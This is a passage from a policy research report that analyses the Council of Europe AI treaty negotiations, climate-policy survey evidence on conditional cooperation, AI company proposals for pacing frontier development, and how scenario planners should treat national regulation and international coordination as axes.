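By January 2024 the talks were deadlocked. The United States and its supporters had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The Commission could not make an equally convincing threat, because many EU governments cared more about attracting signatories than about making the treaty ambitious. Hoxtell names eight of them, including Germany, France and Spain. In Putnam's terms, disagreement inside the EU enlarged its win-set and weakened the Commission's bargaining position.

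Article 3 of the final treaty, published by the Council of Europe (2024), settled the dispute. Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' AI and declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures".

According to Hoxtell, the opt-in won, and the Commission secured a mandatory declaration. The clause is somewhat stronger than a pure opt-in, because no party may ignore private companies. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says that a party need not pass new legislation and may rely on voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite promises companies made for their own reasons.

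The clause made the win-sets overlap by letting each party choose much of its own obligation. The treaty is shallow in this respect, since a country can join without changing how it treats its companies. It is somewhat like an agreement to limit AI training in which every country sets its own limit. Nearly every country could ratify such an agreement, but it would give them little assurance about what the others would do.

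### National security

The United States and the European Commission swapped roles on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, but the Commission could not agree because the EU's ministers did not give it a mandate to do so. Many EU governments insisted that security remained a national responsibility.

According to Hoxtell, American officials had two reasons for their position. They thought governments that respected human rights should not use national security as an excuse to ignore them. They also expected the treaty to open to countries around the world, and thought rules on security agencies would keep out governments, such as China's, that would not accept those rules. The president already directed the American security agencies, so he could probably have promised more about them than about private companies.

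The Council of Europe's (2023) December draft still contained four versions of the security clause. Under the version negotiators finally chose, parties need not apply the treaty to activities protecting their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit under its founding statute. Hoxtell says "other states" supported the EU's position, but does not say whether Britain, Canada or Japan were among them.

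The United States thus got its way on companies and the EU on security. In both cases, the side with less freedom at home prevailed, as the Schelling conjecture predicts, but the treaty became narrower. When domestic constraints limit both sides, each can remove subjects from the agreement, which may then cover only those that neither side objected to.

### How binding the duties are

The negotiators had instructions to write a binding treaty, but they could decide how demanding its obligations would be. The United States had no comprehensive AI law to guide its position and preferred general principles. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility. Campaign groups wanted enforceable rights and explicit bans.

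The final treaty weakened or dropped some duties proposed in the December 2023 draft. One proposal would have made each party create mechanisms for banning or suspending certain uses of AI, but the final treaty only requires each party to assess whether it needs such measures. The negotiators also dropped an article on protecting whistleblowers and another on protecting health and possibly the environment, although the preamble mentions both health and the environment. In the draft, the proposals on bans and whistleblowers and the words about the environment were in brackets because the negotiators had not yet agreed on them. The duty to protect health was dropped even though it had no brackets.

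Much of what remains in the treaty requires parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures. According to the explanatory report, administrative measures, non-binding guidance or existing laws may be enough. Britain's regulators and Japan's guidelines could therefore count towards compliance. The treaty also has a federal clause, which lets a country such as the United States or Canada commit its central government without promising that its states or provinces will comply.

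The treaty does require parties to assess the risks of AI systems throughout their use and to report within two years of joining on what they have done. Each party must also have an independent body with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance, so the negotiators agreed that the treaty would need domestic regulatory capacity. But no international court or inspector would check whether a national body met this standard, and parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

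### A strict law and a weak treaty

The EU could accept weak duties in the treaty partly because it already had a strict law, the AI Act. Its officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty, and Hoxtell reports that they accepted a looser text in return for a more global treaty. A country with no AI law might have needed a demanding treaty to get stricter rules at home.

A weak Council of Europe treaty did not undercut the AI Act, because the treaty sets a minimum. Article 22 lets parties protect people more than the treaty requires, and another article lets EU countries keep applying EU rules among themselves. In the earlier example, by contrast, weak agreements were unacceptable to country A because they would have undercut its strict law.

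The AI Act gave the EU a reason to reject a stronger treaty on national security, but it made a weaker treaty on companies and general duties easier to accept. This supports the view that the effect of domestic rules on a treaty depends on what they contain, not just on how strong they are.

A limit on AI training would probably not work the same way. Europeans lose little if another country protects its own citizens less well from unfair automated decisions. But a country that stopped training more capable models could fall behind a rival that didn't, so a government with strict limits at home would care a great deal about how strict the treaty was for everyone else.

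### Many signatures and one ratification

The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other countries signed the treaty when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan were able to sign on 11 February 2025 without an AI statute. Canada's AI bill had lapsed five weeks earlier, when the parliamentary session ended, and Japan did not pass an AI law until May 2025.

Ratification has been much slower. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed signatures from 20 states and the EU, but only the EU had ratified.

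| Party | Domestic AI law | Declaration on private companies | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Will apply the treaty's principles through the AI Act | May 2026 |
| Norway | None at signing, but expected to adopt the AI Act | Will apply the treaty's principles | No |
| Ukraine | No general AI law | Will take "other appropriate measures" | No |
| United States | No general federal law for AI companies | None yet | No |
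| United Kingdom | No general AI law | None yet | No |
| Canada | No general AI law | None yet | No |
| Japan | 2025 law without penalties | None yet | No |

The pattern fits the view that strong domestic law makes commitments easier. The EU has the strictest law in the table and is the only party to have ratified. The two parties that promised to apply the treaty's principles to companies either had the AI Act or expected to adopt it. But the sample is very small, and the other governments can wait until ratification to make their declarations.

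The EU also had its own reasons to ratify. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated the EU's signing by saying "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. Early members will help write the rules of the treaty's governing conference, and Hoxtell expects the EU to have considerable influence there.

Even the EU took some time to join. Its governments and the Commission disagreed about who had the authority to sign, as MLex reported in *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock*. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the EU completed it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova. The EU planned to comply with the treaty through its AI Act. Eight days before ratification, however, EU governments and members of Parliament provisionally agreed to weaken and delay parts of that law, according to Reuters' *EU countries,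 lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member countries, and then a waiting period of at least three months. It had only one ratification by late October 2026, so it could not enter into force before February 2027. The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts once, and the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so it does not count toward the three. No EU country has joined on its own. Unless some do, the treaty will depend on countries outside the EU, most of which have weaker AI laws.

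The United States is unlikely to ratify the treaty soon. Its negotiators had kept the treaty within the president's existing powers, but President Trump, who revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, did not want to use those powers to join it. Hoxtell considered American ratification highly unlikely while Trump was in office, though the United States remained on the list of signatories in October 2026.

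### Power and the countries that were absent

American influence over the text gives some support to the view that powerful states decide what treaties say. The United States had no vote, yet the other negotiators dropped full coverage of companies largely to get its signature. Without the United States, the treaty would have lacked the home country of many leading AI developers. But American power does not explain why the United States lost the argument over national security. That outcome depended on what EU governments would let the Commission accept.

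Drezner's theory predicts rival or sham standards when the great powers disagree. The United States and the EU agreed on a common text, but the treaty could still become a sham standard if parties rely on measures they already have and nobody enforces the rest. It is too early to tell because no party has yet had to report on its compliance.

China, India and Russia did not take part in the talks. China could join only after the treaty entered into force and every party agreed to invite it. Most of the governments that wrote the treaty were allies or partners with broadly similar views on human rights. Even they needed two years and several exemptions to agree, which suggests that rivals would find it harder. But the United States and China might have a stronger reason to compromise if both feared a dangerous AI race.

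The treaty also generally exempts research on systems that developers have not yet made available. It would not normally cover a secret training run, so negotiators never had to decide who would inspect data centres or how one government would check another's claims.

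## Do voters and AI companies treat national rules and international agreements as substitutes?

The Council of Europe's treaty required so little of AI companies that few voters or executives had reason to fight over it. Both groups would lose something under a binding limit on training. Their willingness to accept one would depend partly on whether they want an international agreement as well as national rules, or think that one makes the other unnecessary.

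Economists call two things complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. A senator who sees a treaty and a domestic AI law as complements will support the treaty more strongly once the law has passed, while one who sees them as substitutes may support the treaty only while there is no law.

The four views of strong regulators differ on whether senators more often treat national rules and international agreements as complements or as substitutes. The view that strong regulators make agreements easier assumes complements, and the view that they make agreements harder assumes substitutes. If the effect depends on the kind of strength, a testing law and a cap on training might have opposite effects on the same senator's support for an agreement. If power decides the outcome, her opinion matters only when a president needs her vote.

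### What voters want on climate change

The best evidence on voters comes from climate policy, where, as with AI, a country bears the burden of its own restraint but shares the benefits with others. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) asked whether people want their country to act only if others do. They began with two existing polls that together covered 26 countries.

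In the first poll, from 2009, an average of 79 percent of people in the United States and 12 European countries wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. The other 21 percent wanted to do only as much as others. The second poll, by the World Bank, asked people in 16 countries what their government should do if other countries reached an agreement, and if they didn't.

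| Preferred policy | Average of 16 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Act whatever others do | 86% | 73% |
| Act only if others act | 8% | 12% |
| Act only if others don't | 3% | 3% |
| Never act | 4% | 13% |

Only the 3 percent who would act if others didn't were clearly treating foreign action as a substitute for their own.

Tingley and Tomz then surveyed 708 Americans online. Respondents read about five situations, from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large cut, and said what the United States should do in each. Tingley and Tomz scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and more than 70 when they made large ones. It didn't fall when other countries burned more. About 55 percent of respondents gave the same answer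 in all five situations, 23 percent consistently wanted the United States to follow other countries and 5 percent consistently wanted it to do the opposite. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by two to one in the sample, but the pattern was similar in both parties.

In a randomised experiment in the same study, half the respondents read about a country that had said it would cut its use of fossil fuels but then increased it. The other half read the same story, except that the country had promised the cuts in a treaty. The treaty raised support for cutting off trade with the country from 37 to 51 percent, and support for criticising it publicly from 48 to 59 percent. Almost nobody in either group wanted the United States to retaliate by burning more fuel. A treaty can therefore give voters a reason to punish foreign cheating that a domestic law doesn't, which makes treaties and domestic laws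 look more like complements.

Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, found that people care a lot about what other countries do when choosing between agreements. They surveyed 8,500 people in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom about hypothetical treaties with different features. According to Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, raising the average household cost from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP lowered support by 10 percentage points. Raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 increased support by about 15 points. People also preferred treaties with independent monitoring and penalties for countries that missed their targets. Changing the design turned majority opposition into majority support in three of the countries, but in the United States it raised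 support only from 29 to 47 percent.

These results are compatible with Tingley and Tomz's, because the two studies asked different questions. A voter might want her country to cut emissions whatever other countries do and still prefer a treaty that covers 80 countries to one that covers 20.

In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a national carbon tax, and told a random half that other major economies would adopt one too. That raised support from 53 to 59 percent. But it made almost no difference among people who had also read that the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging effects of climate change. If voters respond to AI agreements the same way, adding China to an agreement would win over few of those who thought it was useless.

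*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high emissions, in which a government's pledge increased support in other countries for ambitious climate policy only if the pledge was unconditional. An American AI law that applied regardless of what China did might therefore increase foreign support for AI regulation more than an offer to regulate only if China regulated too. Negotiators might still prefer the conditional offer, because it gives them something to trade.

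These studies test how foreign action affects support for policy at home, or which treaty people prefer. They don't show whether a law already in force changes support for a treaty. The closest evidence concerns two domestic policies. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found in a series of experiments that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose to enrol households in green electricity by default. The default seemed to offer a painless solution, and the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve. A weak AI law could reduce support for a treaty in the same way if voters overestimated what the law did.

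### Why senators may be harder to satisfy than voters

American senators have been much less willing than voters to act alone. In 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement limiting its emissions unless the agreement also set commitments for developing countries. In nine polls between 2002 and 2013 that Tingley and Tomz compiled, about 80 percent of Americans with an opinion wanted their country to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did. Only 9 percent wanted to wait for both industrialised and developing countries to do the same.

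One explanation, from *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020), is that climate policy is mainly a domestic fight between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, and that fear of free-riding by other countries matters less. A coal company opposes limits on coal whether or not China accepts them. Senators who want to protect that company can still talk about China, because it is a more respectable reason for voting no. On this account, a treaty that also bound China would win few of their votes.

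*Comment*, a published reply by Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), summarises the two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger set out to test. If free-riding were the main problem, governments should match one another's policies, and they should do little until a formal agreement limits free-riding. Aklin and Mildenberger thought neither prediction fitted the record.

But free-riding can be a serious problem even when neither prediction holds. Suppose two countries each gain 4 from every unit of restraint that either one shows, and a country loses *x*² by showing *x* units itself. Each does best by choosing 2 units, whatever the other does, and ends up with a net gain of 12. If both chose 4 units, each would have a net gain of 16. An observer who saw both governments showing restraint without a treaty, and neither responding to the other, might conclude that they didn't need a treaty.

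For AI, the important question is how many opponents of a training limit would change their minds if China accepted the same limit. If their real objection is the cost to American companies, few would change their minds, and compensation might work better, as it did with the French prune growers.

### What AI polls can and can't tell us

Simple polls find strong American support for AI rules. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, surveyed more than 3,000 adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it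 is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

These answers show that many people accept slower progress in principle, but not what they would want if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies didn't. To find out, researchers would need to tell one random group that China had accepted the same rule and another that it had refused. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI, so the climate studies are the best available guide.

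Evidence from climate policy may overstate how willing voters would be to act alone on AI. If China burns more coal, the damage spreads around the world and China suffers too, but if it builds a more capable AI model, it might gain a military advantage over the United States. A voter who would cut emissions whatever China did could reasonably refuse to limit AI unless China did too.

### What the companies ask for, and in what order

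AI companies talk about foreign competition more than voters do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to a game in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each has a reason not to go first. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 address this problem in different ways.

The first was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It didn't ask for a domestic law, or for anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signers included senior executives.

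Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count from the first evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, wanted to start with more domestic transparency about training and its risks, because the public can't make democratic decisions without that information. But he thought transparency alone wouldn't stop an international race, and wanted work on verifiable coordination between countries to begin as well.

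In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a fuller sequence in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

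In November, Amodei (2026) turned to American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five elements for a federal bill: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace development more generally. Amodei still wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. He rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

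Amodei treats national rules and international agreements as complements in one respect. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, so a domestic requirement for them would help make an international promise believable. But the export controls he supports act more like a substitute, because they make a treaty less attractive to Washington. Anthropic has likewise argued, in a paper on the race with China, that democracies must lead in AI and that chip controls help preserve their advantage.

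Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the third proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

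| Proposal | Who would have to act | What it asks for | Would it restrict American companies before China agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | The US government, with other countries | Tools for slowing development later | No |
| Amodei's November essay | Congress | Five legal requirements for the leading developers | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman | AI companies | Shared limits on what models can do | Yes, if they agreed without Chinese companies |

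Only Amodei's plan clearly starts with binding national rules. But the OpenAI proposal might also need Congress to act, since American competitors who agree to hold back their products could break antitrust law. A domestic law permitting such agreements would make it easier for companies to cooperate with one another and eventually with companies abroad.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. If Sacks is right, the leading companies want national rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and would have little reason to support a treaty that also restricted their own most profitable work.

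Anthropic does have interests at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing down, and was about to sell shares to the public. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposed. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for audits and host evaluators more easily than a new one. But Karpf, unlike Sacks, isn't hostile to regulation. He thinks governments should restrain the race between AI companies, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

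Some details of the plan don't fit the charge well. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for a single national rule that shielded it from state laws and lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei asks for the opposite. He wants states to be free to go further than the federal government in most areas, and says that following the rules should not protect a company from liability for harm. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to his September essay, which would be odd if it mainly helped Anthropic, though less odd if all three expected the rules to keep out newcomers.

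A company's motives may matter less than what it would do once the rules existed. American chemical companies had commercial reasons for supporting the Montreal Protocol, and self-interested AI companies could help a treaty in the same way if domestic rules cost them enough.

### The argument that China must accept limits first

Other critics accept that AI may need limits but object to adopting national rules first. They argue that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies continued without slowing down and caught up. The United States would then have less to offer in negotiations, and China would have less reason to accept limits at all. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made a version of this case in September and endorsed President Trump's posts about winning the race. Amodei's second essay got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic,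 according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

The strength of this argument depends on how much delay the rules would cause. Amodei's speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumed that American models were about seven months ahead. If each wait held up progress for its full length and Chinese companies lost no time, three 60-day waits would use up about six months of that lead, while three 90-day waits would add up to about nine months, more than the entire lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

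According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to the worry about losing the lead by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips as part of this approach. This is a serious answer, but it creates another obstacle to a treaty, because China would have to negotiate limits on its AI with a government that was also trying to keep it behind.

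Critics who want China to go first would postpone domestic regulation, but the United States would need much of that law for a verified agreement, which would require American companies to accept inspections too. The order matters less if Congress passes a law that takes effect only when China accepts equivalent limits, although the climate experiments suggest that a conditional offer may win less public support abroad.

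### Would the support survive a costly agreement?

Voters' support for an AI agreement would probably fall as its cost rose, but it might recover somewhat if China took part. In the climate surveys, expanding an agreement from 20 countries to 80 gained more support than doubling the cost lost. An AI agreement between two countries can't add countries, so China's participation would have to reassure voters about as much as those 60 extra countries did. It might, because voters mostly associate the danger of a foreign race with China, but nobody has measured the effect.

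The companies have so far supported measures that burden them relatively little. Anthropic has backed state transparency laws without any foreign equivalent, and Amodei has called for going further, with binding rules modelled on those for aviation. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the company has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one it wants in law. It has also delayed a stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice when competitors are moving fast. Its shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the sacrifice to hurt the company much. An agreement that stopped Anthropic from training a profitable model for a year would test its support much more severely.

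A fairly simple experiment could settle much of the question about voters. Researchers would describe a treaty that limited AI training at a stated cost to each household. They would tell a randomly chosen group that Congress had already passed a strict AI law and tell the rest that it had not. If support for the treaty was higher among those who read about the law, that would suggest voters see the two as complements, while lower support would suggest they see them as substitutes. The study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points. Testing whether the law's effect also depended on China's participation would take four groups and roughly 8,700 people. A parallel survey of congressional staff would be smaller but perhaps more useful, because senators and voters diverged so far on climate.

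Lobbying records could provide similar evidence about companies. American companies must report every quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they took, so researchers would also need the companies' letters to Congress and the amendments they proposed. The clearest test would come if Congress made a 60-day wait compulsory. Companies that saw national and international rules as complements would then lobby for Chinese developers to face the same wait, while companies that had only wanted to look responsible would lobby to shorten or repeal it.

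## Should scenario planners use one governance axis or two?

If many voters and companies want national rules instead of international agreements, or the reverse, a single governance axis would leave out some likely futures. But scenario planners have practical reasons to keep the number of axes small.

### Why planners want few axes

Scenario planners describe several futures and check how an organisation's plans would fare in each. In the most common method, the two-by-two matrix, they choose the two factors they consider most important and uncertain, cross them as axes, and write a story for each of the four quadrants. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits the method to Pierre Wack, who worked for the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and reports that consultants had come to use it as the default for all their scenario work.

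Every extra axis doubles the number of combinations. FoAM, a network of artists and researchers that publishes a guide to the method, warns that participants find it hard to think about more than two dimensions at once. For the first edition of its AI scenarios, in 2023, the UK Government Office for Science started with five axes, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, has six axes, which give 64 combinations, but it still includes only five scenarios.

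A planner who wants a two-by-two matrix about AI may have only one axis for governance. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its AI scenarios on the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, which left no axis for governance. A planner who kept speed and added both national regulation and international coordination would have eight combinations instead of four.

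The two axes of a matrix also have to be able to vary separately. The consultancy Mutomorro advises choosing axes that are "genuinely independent of each other", because the quadrants won't differ in a useful way if one uncertainty drives the other. For example, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) crosses social cohesion with the speed of technology adoption. Its two mixed quadrants are a fragmented world of technology elites and marginalised communities, and a united society with stagnant technology. If cohesion always rose with the speed of adoption, neither could happen, and planners would have only two usable scenarios.

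The method doesn't require the two axes to be strictly independent, though. Two factors can be fairly strongly correlated and still leave all four quadrants plausible enough to plan for. The choice between one axis and two depends on how likely the mixed quadrants are and what would happen in them.

Planners also use axes more loosely than the guides suggest. *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (van 't Klooster and van Asselt, 2006) reports on two years of observing professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute. The axes didn't bring different perspectives into line there, although theorists had often claimed they would. The futurists used them in three ways, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" or a "foundation". If these metaphors mean what they suggest, merging two factors into one axis is riskier for a team that treats its axes as a backbone, because whatever the axes leave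 out will probably stay out. A team that treats them as scaffolding can discard them later and still write a mixed world.

### The case for merging

One event can move both factors in the same direction. The change of president from Biden to Trump weakened both within about a year. Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers to report large training runs, a rule that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cites as an example of domestic regulation. His government also turned against global governance of AI. The 2026 midterms might push both factors the other way. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that they could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

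A serious AI accident could also lead to both domestic regulation and international negotiations, since frightened voters might demand inspectors at home and talks with other countries. In that scenario, a planner would lose little by combining the two on one axis.

National regulation and international coordination may also strengthen each other over time. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that governments can start with domestic schemes and arrangements between two countries, without waiting for a comprehensive agreement, and then extend coordination through overlapping coalitions as trust grows. On this view, strong regulators and close coordination are different stages of one process, and a single axis could represent how far it has gone.

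*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) goes further, explicitly treating international coordination as a condition for governing AI infrastructure rather than a separate layer of governance. Taken literally, this would rule out only one of the two mixed worlds, the one with strong national governance but no coordination. Countries with weak regulators could still coordinate, because coordination would be necessary for strong governance but would not guarantee it. The argument also fits managing a global chip supply chain, which a country can hardly do alone, better than it fits withdrawing a chatbot, which one country can order a company to do.

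People who propose domestic regulation and international agreements as a package often expect the parts to arrive at different times. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that domestic regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips and an allied public-private project could together reassure governments, but that the world is unlikely to adopt all four at once. It notes that domestic regulation of nuclear power developed over about seventy years. If AI institutions also arrive one by one, the world could have only part of the package for years. Scenarios for 2030 would need to account for that period, though scenarios for 2060 might leave it out.

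### The case for splitting

Nobody knows whether the link between domestic regulation and international agreement is positive, negative or close to zero. It would be positive if capable regulators mainly make a government's promises credible, negative if they mainly make it less afraid of talks failing, and weak if leaders strike deals for reasons of power. It may also depend on the kind of regulatory strength, since legal authority and demanding rules can have different effects. Planners who merge the two axes assume a strong positive link, and later users of the scenarios may not notice that assumption.

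A common cause can also move the two factors in opposite directions. Rivalry between the United States and China might lead both governments to build up controls over their AI companies and become less willing to coordinate internationally. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes something like this already happening. It presents the American and Chinese action plans and the foreign reach of the EU's AI Act as instruments of geopolitical competition, and international coordination as a weak patchwork of bodies and declarations.

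Even if two factors have a strong positive correlation, a government might not be able to move one by changing the other. If accidents are the only reason that regulators and coordination grow together, a government that doubled its regulator's budget in a year without accidents would get a bigger regulator but no more coordination. Scenario planners mostly want to compare policies, so they need to know why two factors move together as well as how often.

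Different policies affect the two axes. A legislature can strengthen a regulator with a statute, a budget and better salaries for engineers. Leaders can open a channel to a rival government without any of these, as Trump and Xi did in 2026 while American testing remained voluntary.

The technical tools also differ somewhat. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are running, and rates the role of each under domestic regulation and under international agreements. Seven are primary levers for domestic regulation and five for international agreements, but only one is primary for both. Fourteen of the twenty play different roles in the two settings.

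These ratings are judgements, and they also give some support to merging the two axes. Every lever that is primary in one setting has at least a supporting role in the other, so a country that developed tools for its own regulator would have part of what an international agreement needed. This suggests that domestic and international governance are positively linked, but not closely enough to treat them as one.

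The Government Office for Science has faced similar choices, and has split some factors and merged others. In 2026 it separated AI adoption from labour displacement, to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. It also moved limits on inputs such as data and computing power into its AI capability axis, because they had "a more direct correlation" with capability. Global cooperation has its own axis. At the low end, rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict, and at the high end, nations agree on shared standards while still competing.

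Because the office gave cooperation its own axis, it could describe a future, "Transformation Economy", in which AI systems are generally safe but cooperation is weak. A single axis running from unsafe and uncooperative to safe and cooperative could not have represented that combination.

The British scenarios, however, have no axis for national regulation. The office left out any intervention by the UK government so that officials could test policies against each scenario. Those officials can largely choose how strong the British regulator is, but they cannot be sure how Washington and Beijing will act. A company with customers in twenty countries controls neither, so it might need an axis for each. Planners should therefore ask who will use the scenarios before asking whether two factors correlate.

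Choosing the wrong axes may make plans much worse. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which identifies the capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis, compared scenarios involving different classes of threat and found that they varied about as much within a class as between classes. It concluded that the axes behind the scenarios matter more for planning than the labels on the threats.

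### How climate researchers bundled institutions with cooperation

Climate researchers have built an influential set of scenarios that combines many factors in a few stories. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) describes these five "shared socioeconomic pathways", or SSPs, for the twenty-first century. Each covers population, economics, technology, institutions and the environment, and researchers turn the stories into numbers for their models. Each story includes both institutions and international cooperation, but the summary lists them separately.

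| Pathway | International cooperation | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Effective | Effective nationally and internationally |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Relatively weak | Uneven, with modest effectiveness |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Weak and uneven | Weak global institutions; national governments dominate |
| SSP4, inequality | Effective for the connected global economy, not for vulnerable people | Effective for elites, not for everyone else |
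| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Effective for development, more limited for the environment | Increasingly effective, especially at supporting competitive markets |

In four of the five pathways, cooperation and institutions are about equally effective, which seems to support merging the two axes. The exception is SSP3, where national governments dominate decisions while global cooperation is weak. But SSP3 is only a partial example of strong regulators without coordination. Its governments turn inward and control their economies more tightly, but its institutions are ineffective and land use is hardly regulated.

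O'Neill and colleagues could bundle so many factors because they began with outcomes. They wanted pathways in which cutting emissions and adapting to climate change would each be easy or hard. They then asked experts which features of society would produce each combination. Earlier climate scenarios had usually started with driving forces, such as whether the world was becoming more regional or more global.

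AI planners could copy this approach. Their two axes might be how hard it would be to stop a dangerous training run and how hard it would be to limit the harm from a model already in use. Planners would then need a plausible account of regulators and coordination for each combination, but neither would need its own axis. A world in which a dangerous run was hard to stop but released models did little harm might well have strong national regulators and no agreement with rivals, so the scenarios could still include mixed worlds.

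Bundling left gaps in the climate scenarios. O'Neill and colleagues found that their set had no pathway that combined low economic growth with high sustainability, or fairly high growth with low sustainability, and they suggested variants to cover both. They also acknowledged that more than one story could produce the same outcome.

The SSPs are also a limited precedent because they deliberately leave out climate policy, so that researchers can add different policies to the same pathway. In the SSPs, "institutions" means the general quality of government, not the strength of a climate regulator. In AI scenarios, national regulation and international coordination may be the policies under discussion, and combining them on one axis would make it harder to compare a plan that strengthens one with a plan that strengthens the other.

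### How much probability the mixed worlds hold

Suppose planners give strong national regulators a probability of 0.4 and close international coordination a probability of 0.3, both invented numbers. They still have to decide how the two are linked, which they can do by estimating the chance of coordination when regulators are strong and when they are weak. The table compares three links, all of which keep the overall chance of coordination at 0.3.

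| | Strong positive link | No link | Negative link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coordination if regulators are strong | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Chance of coordination if regulators are weak | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Strong regulators and coordination | 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
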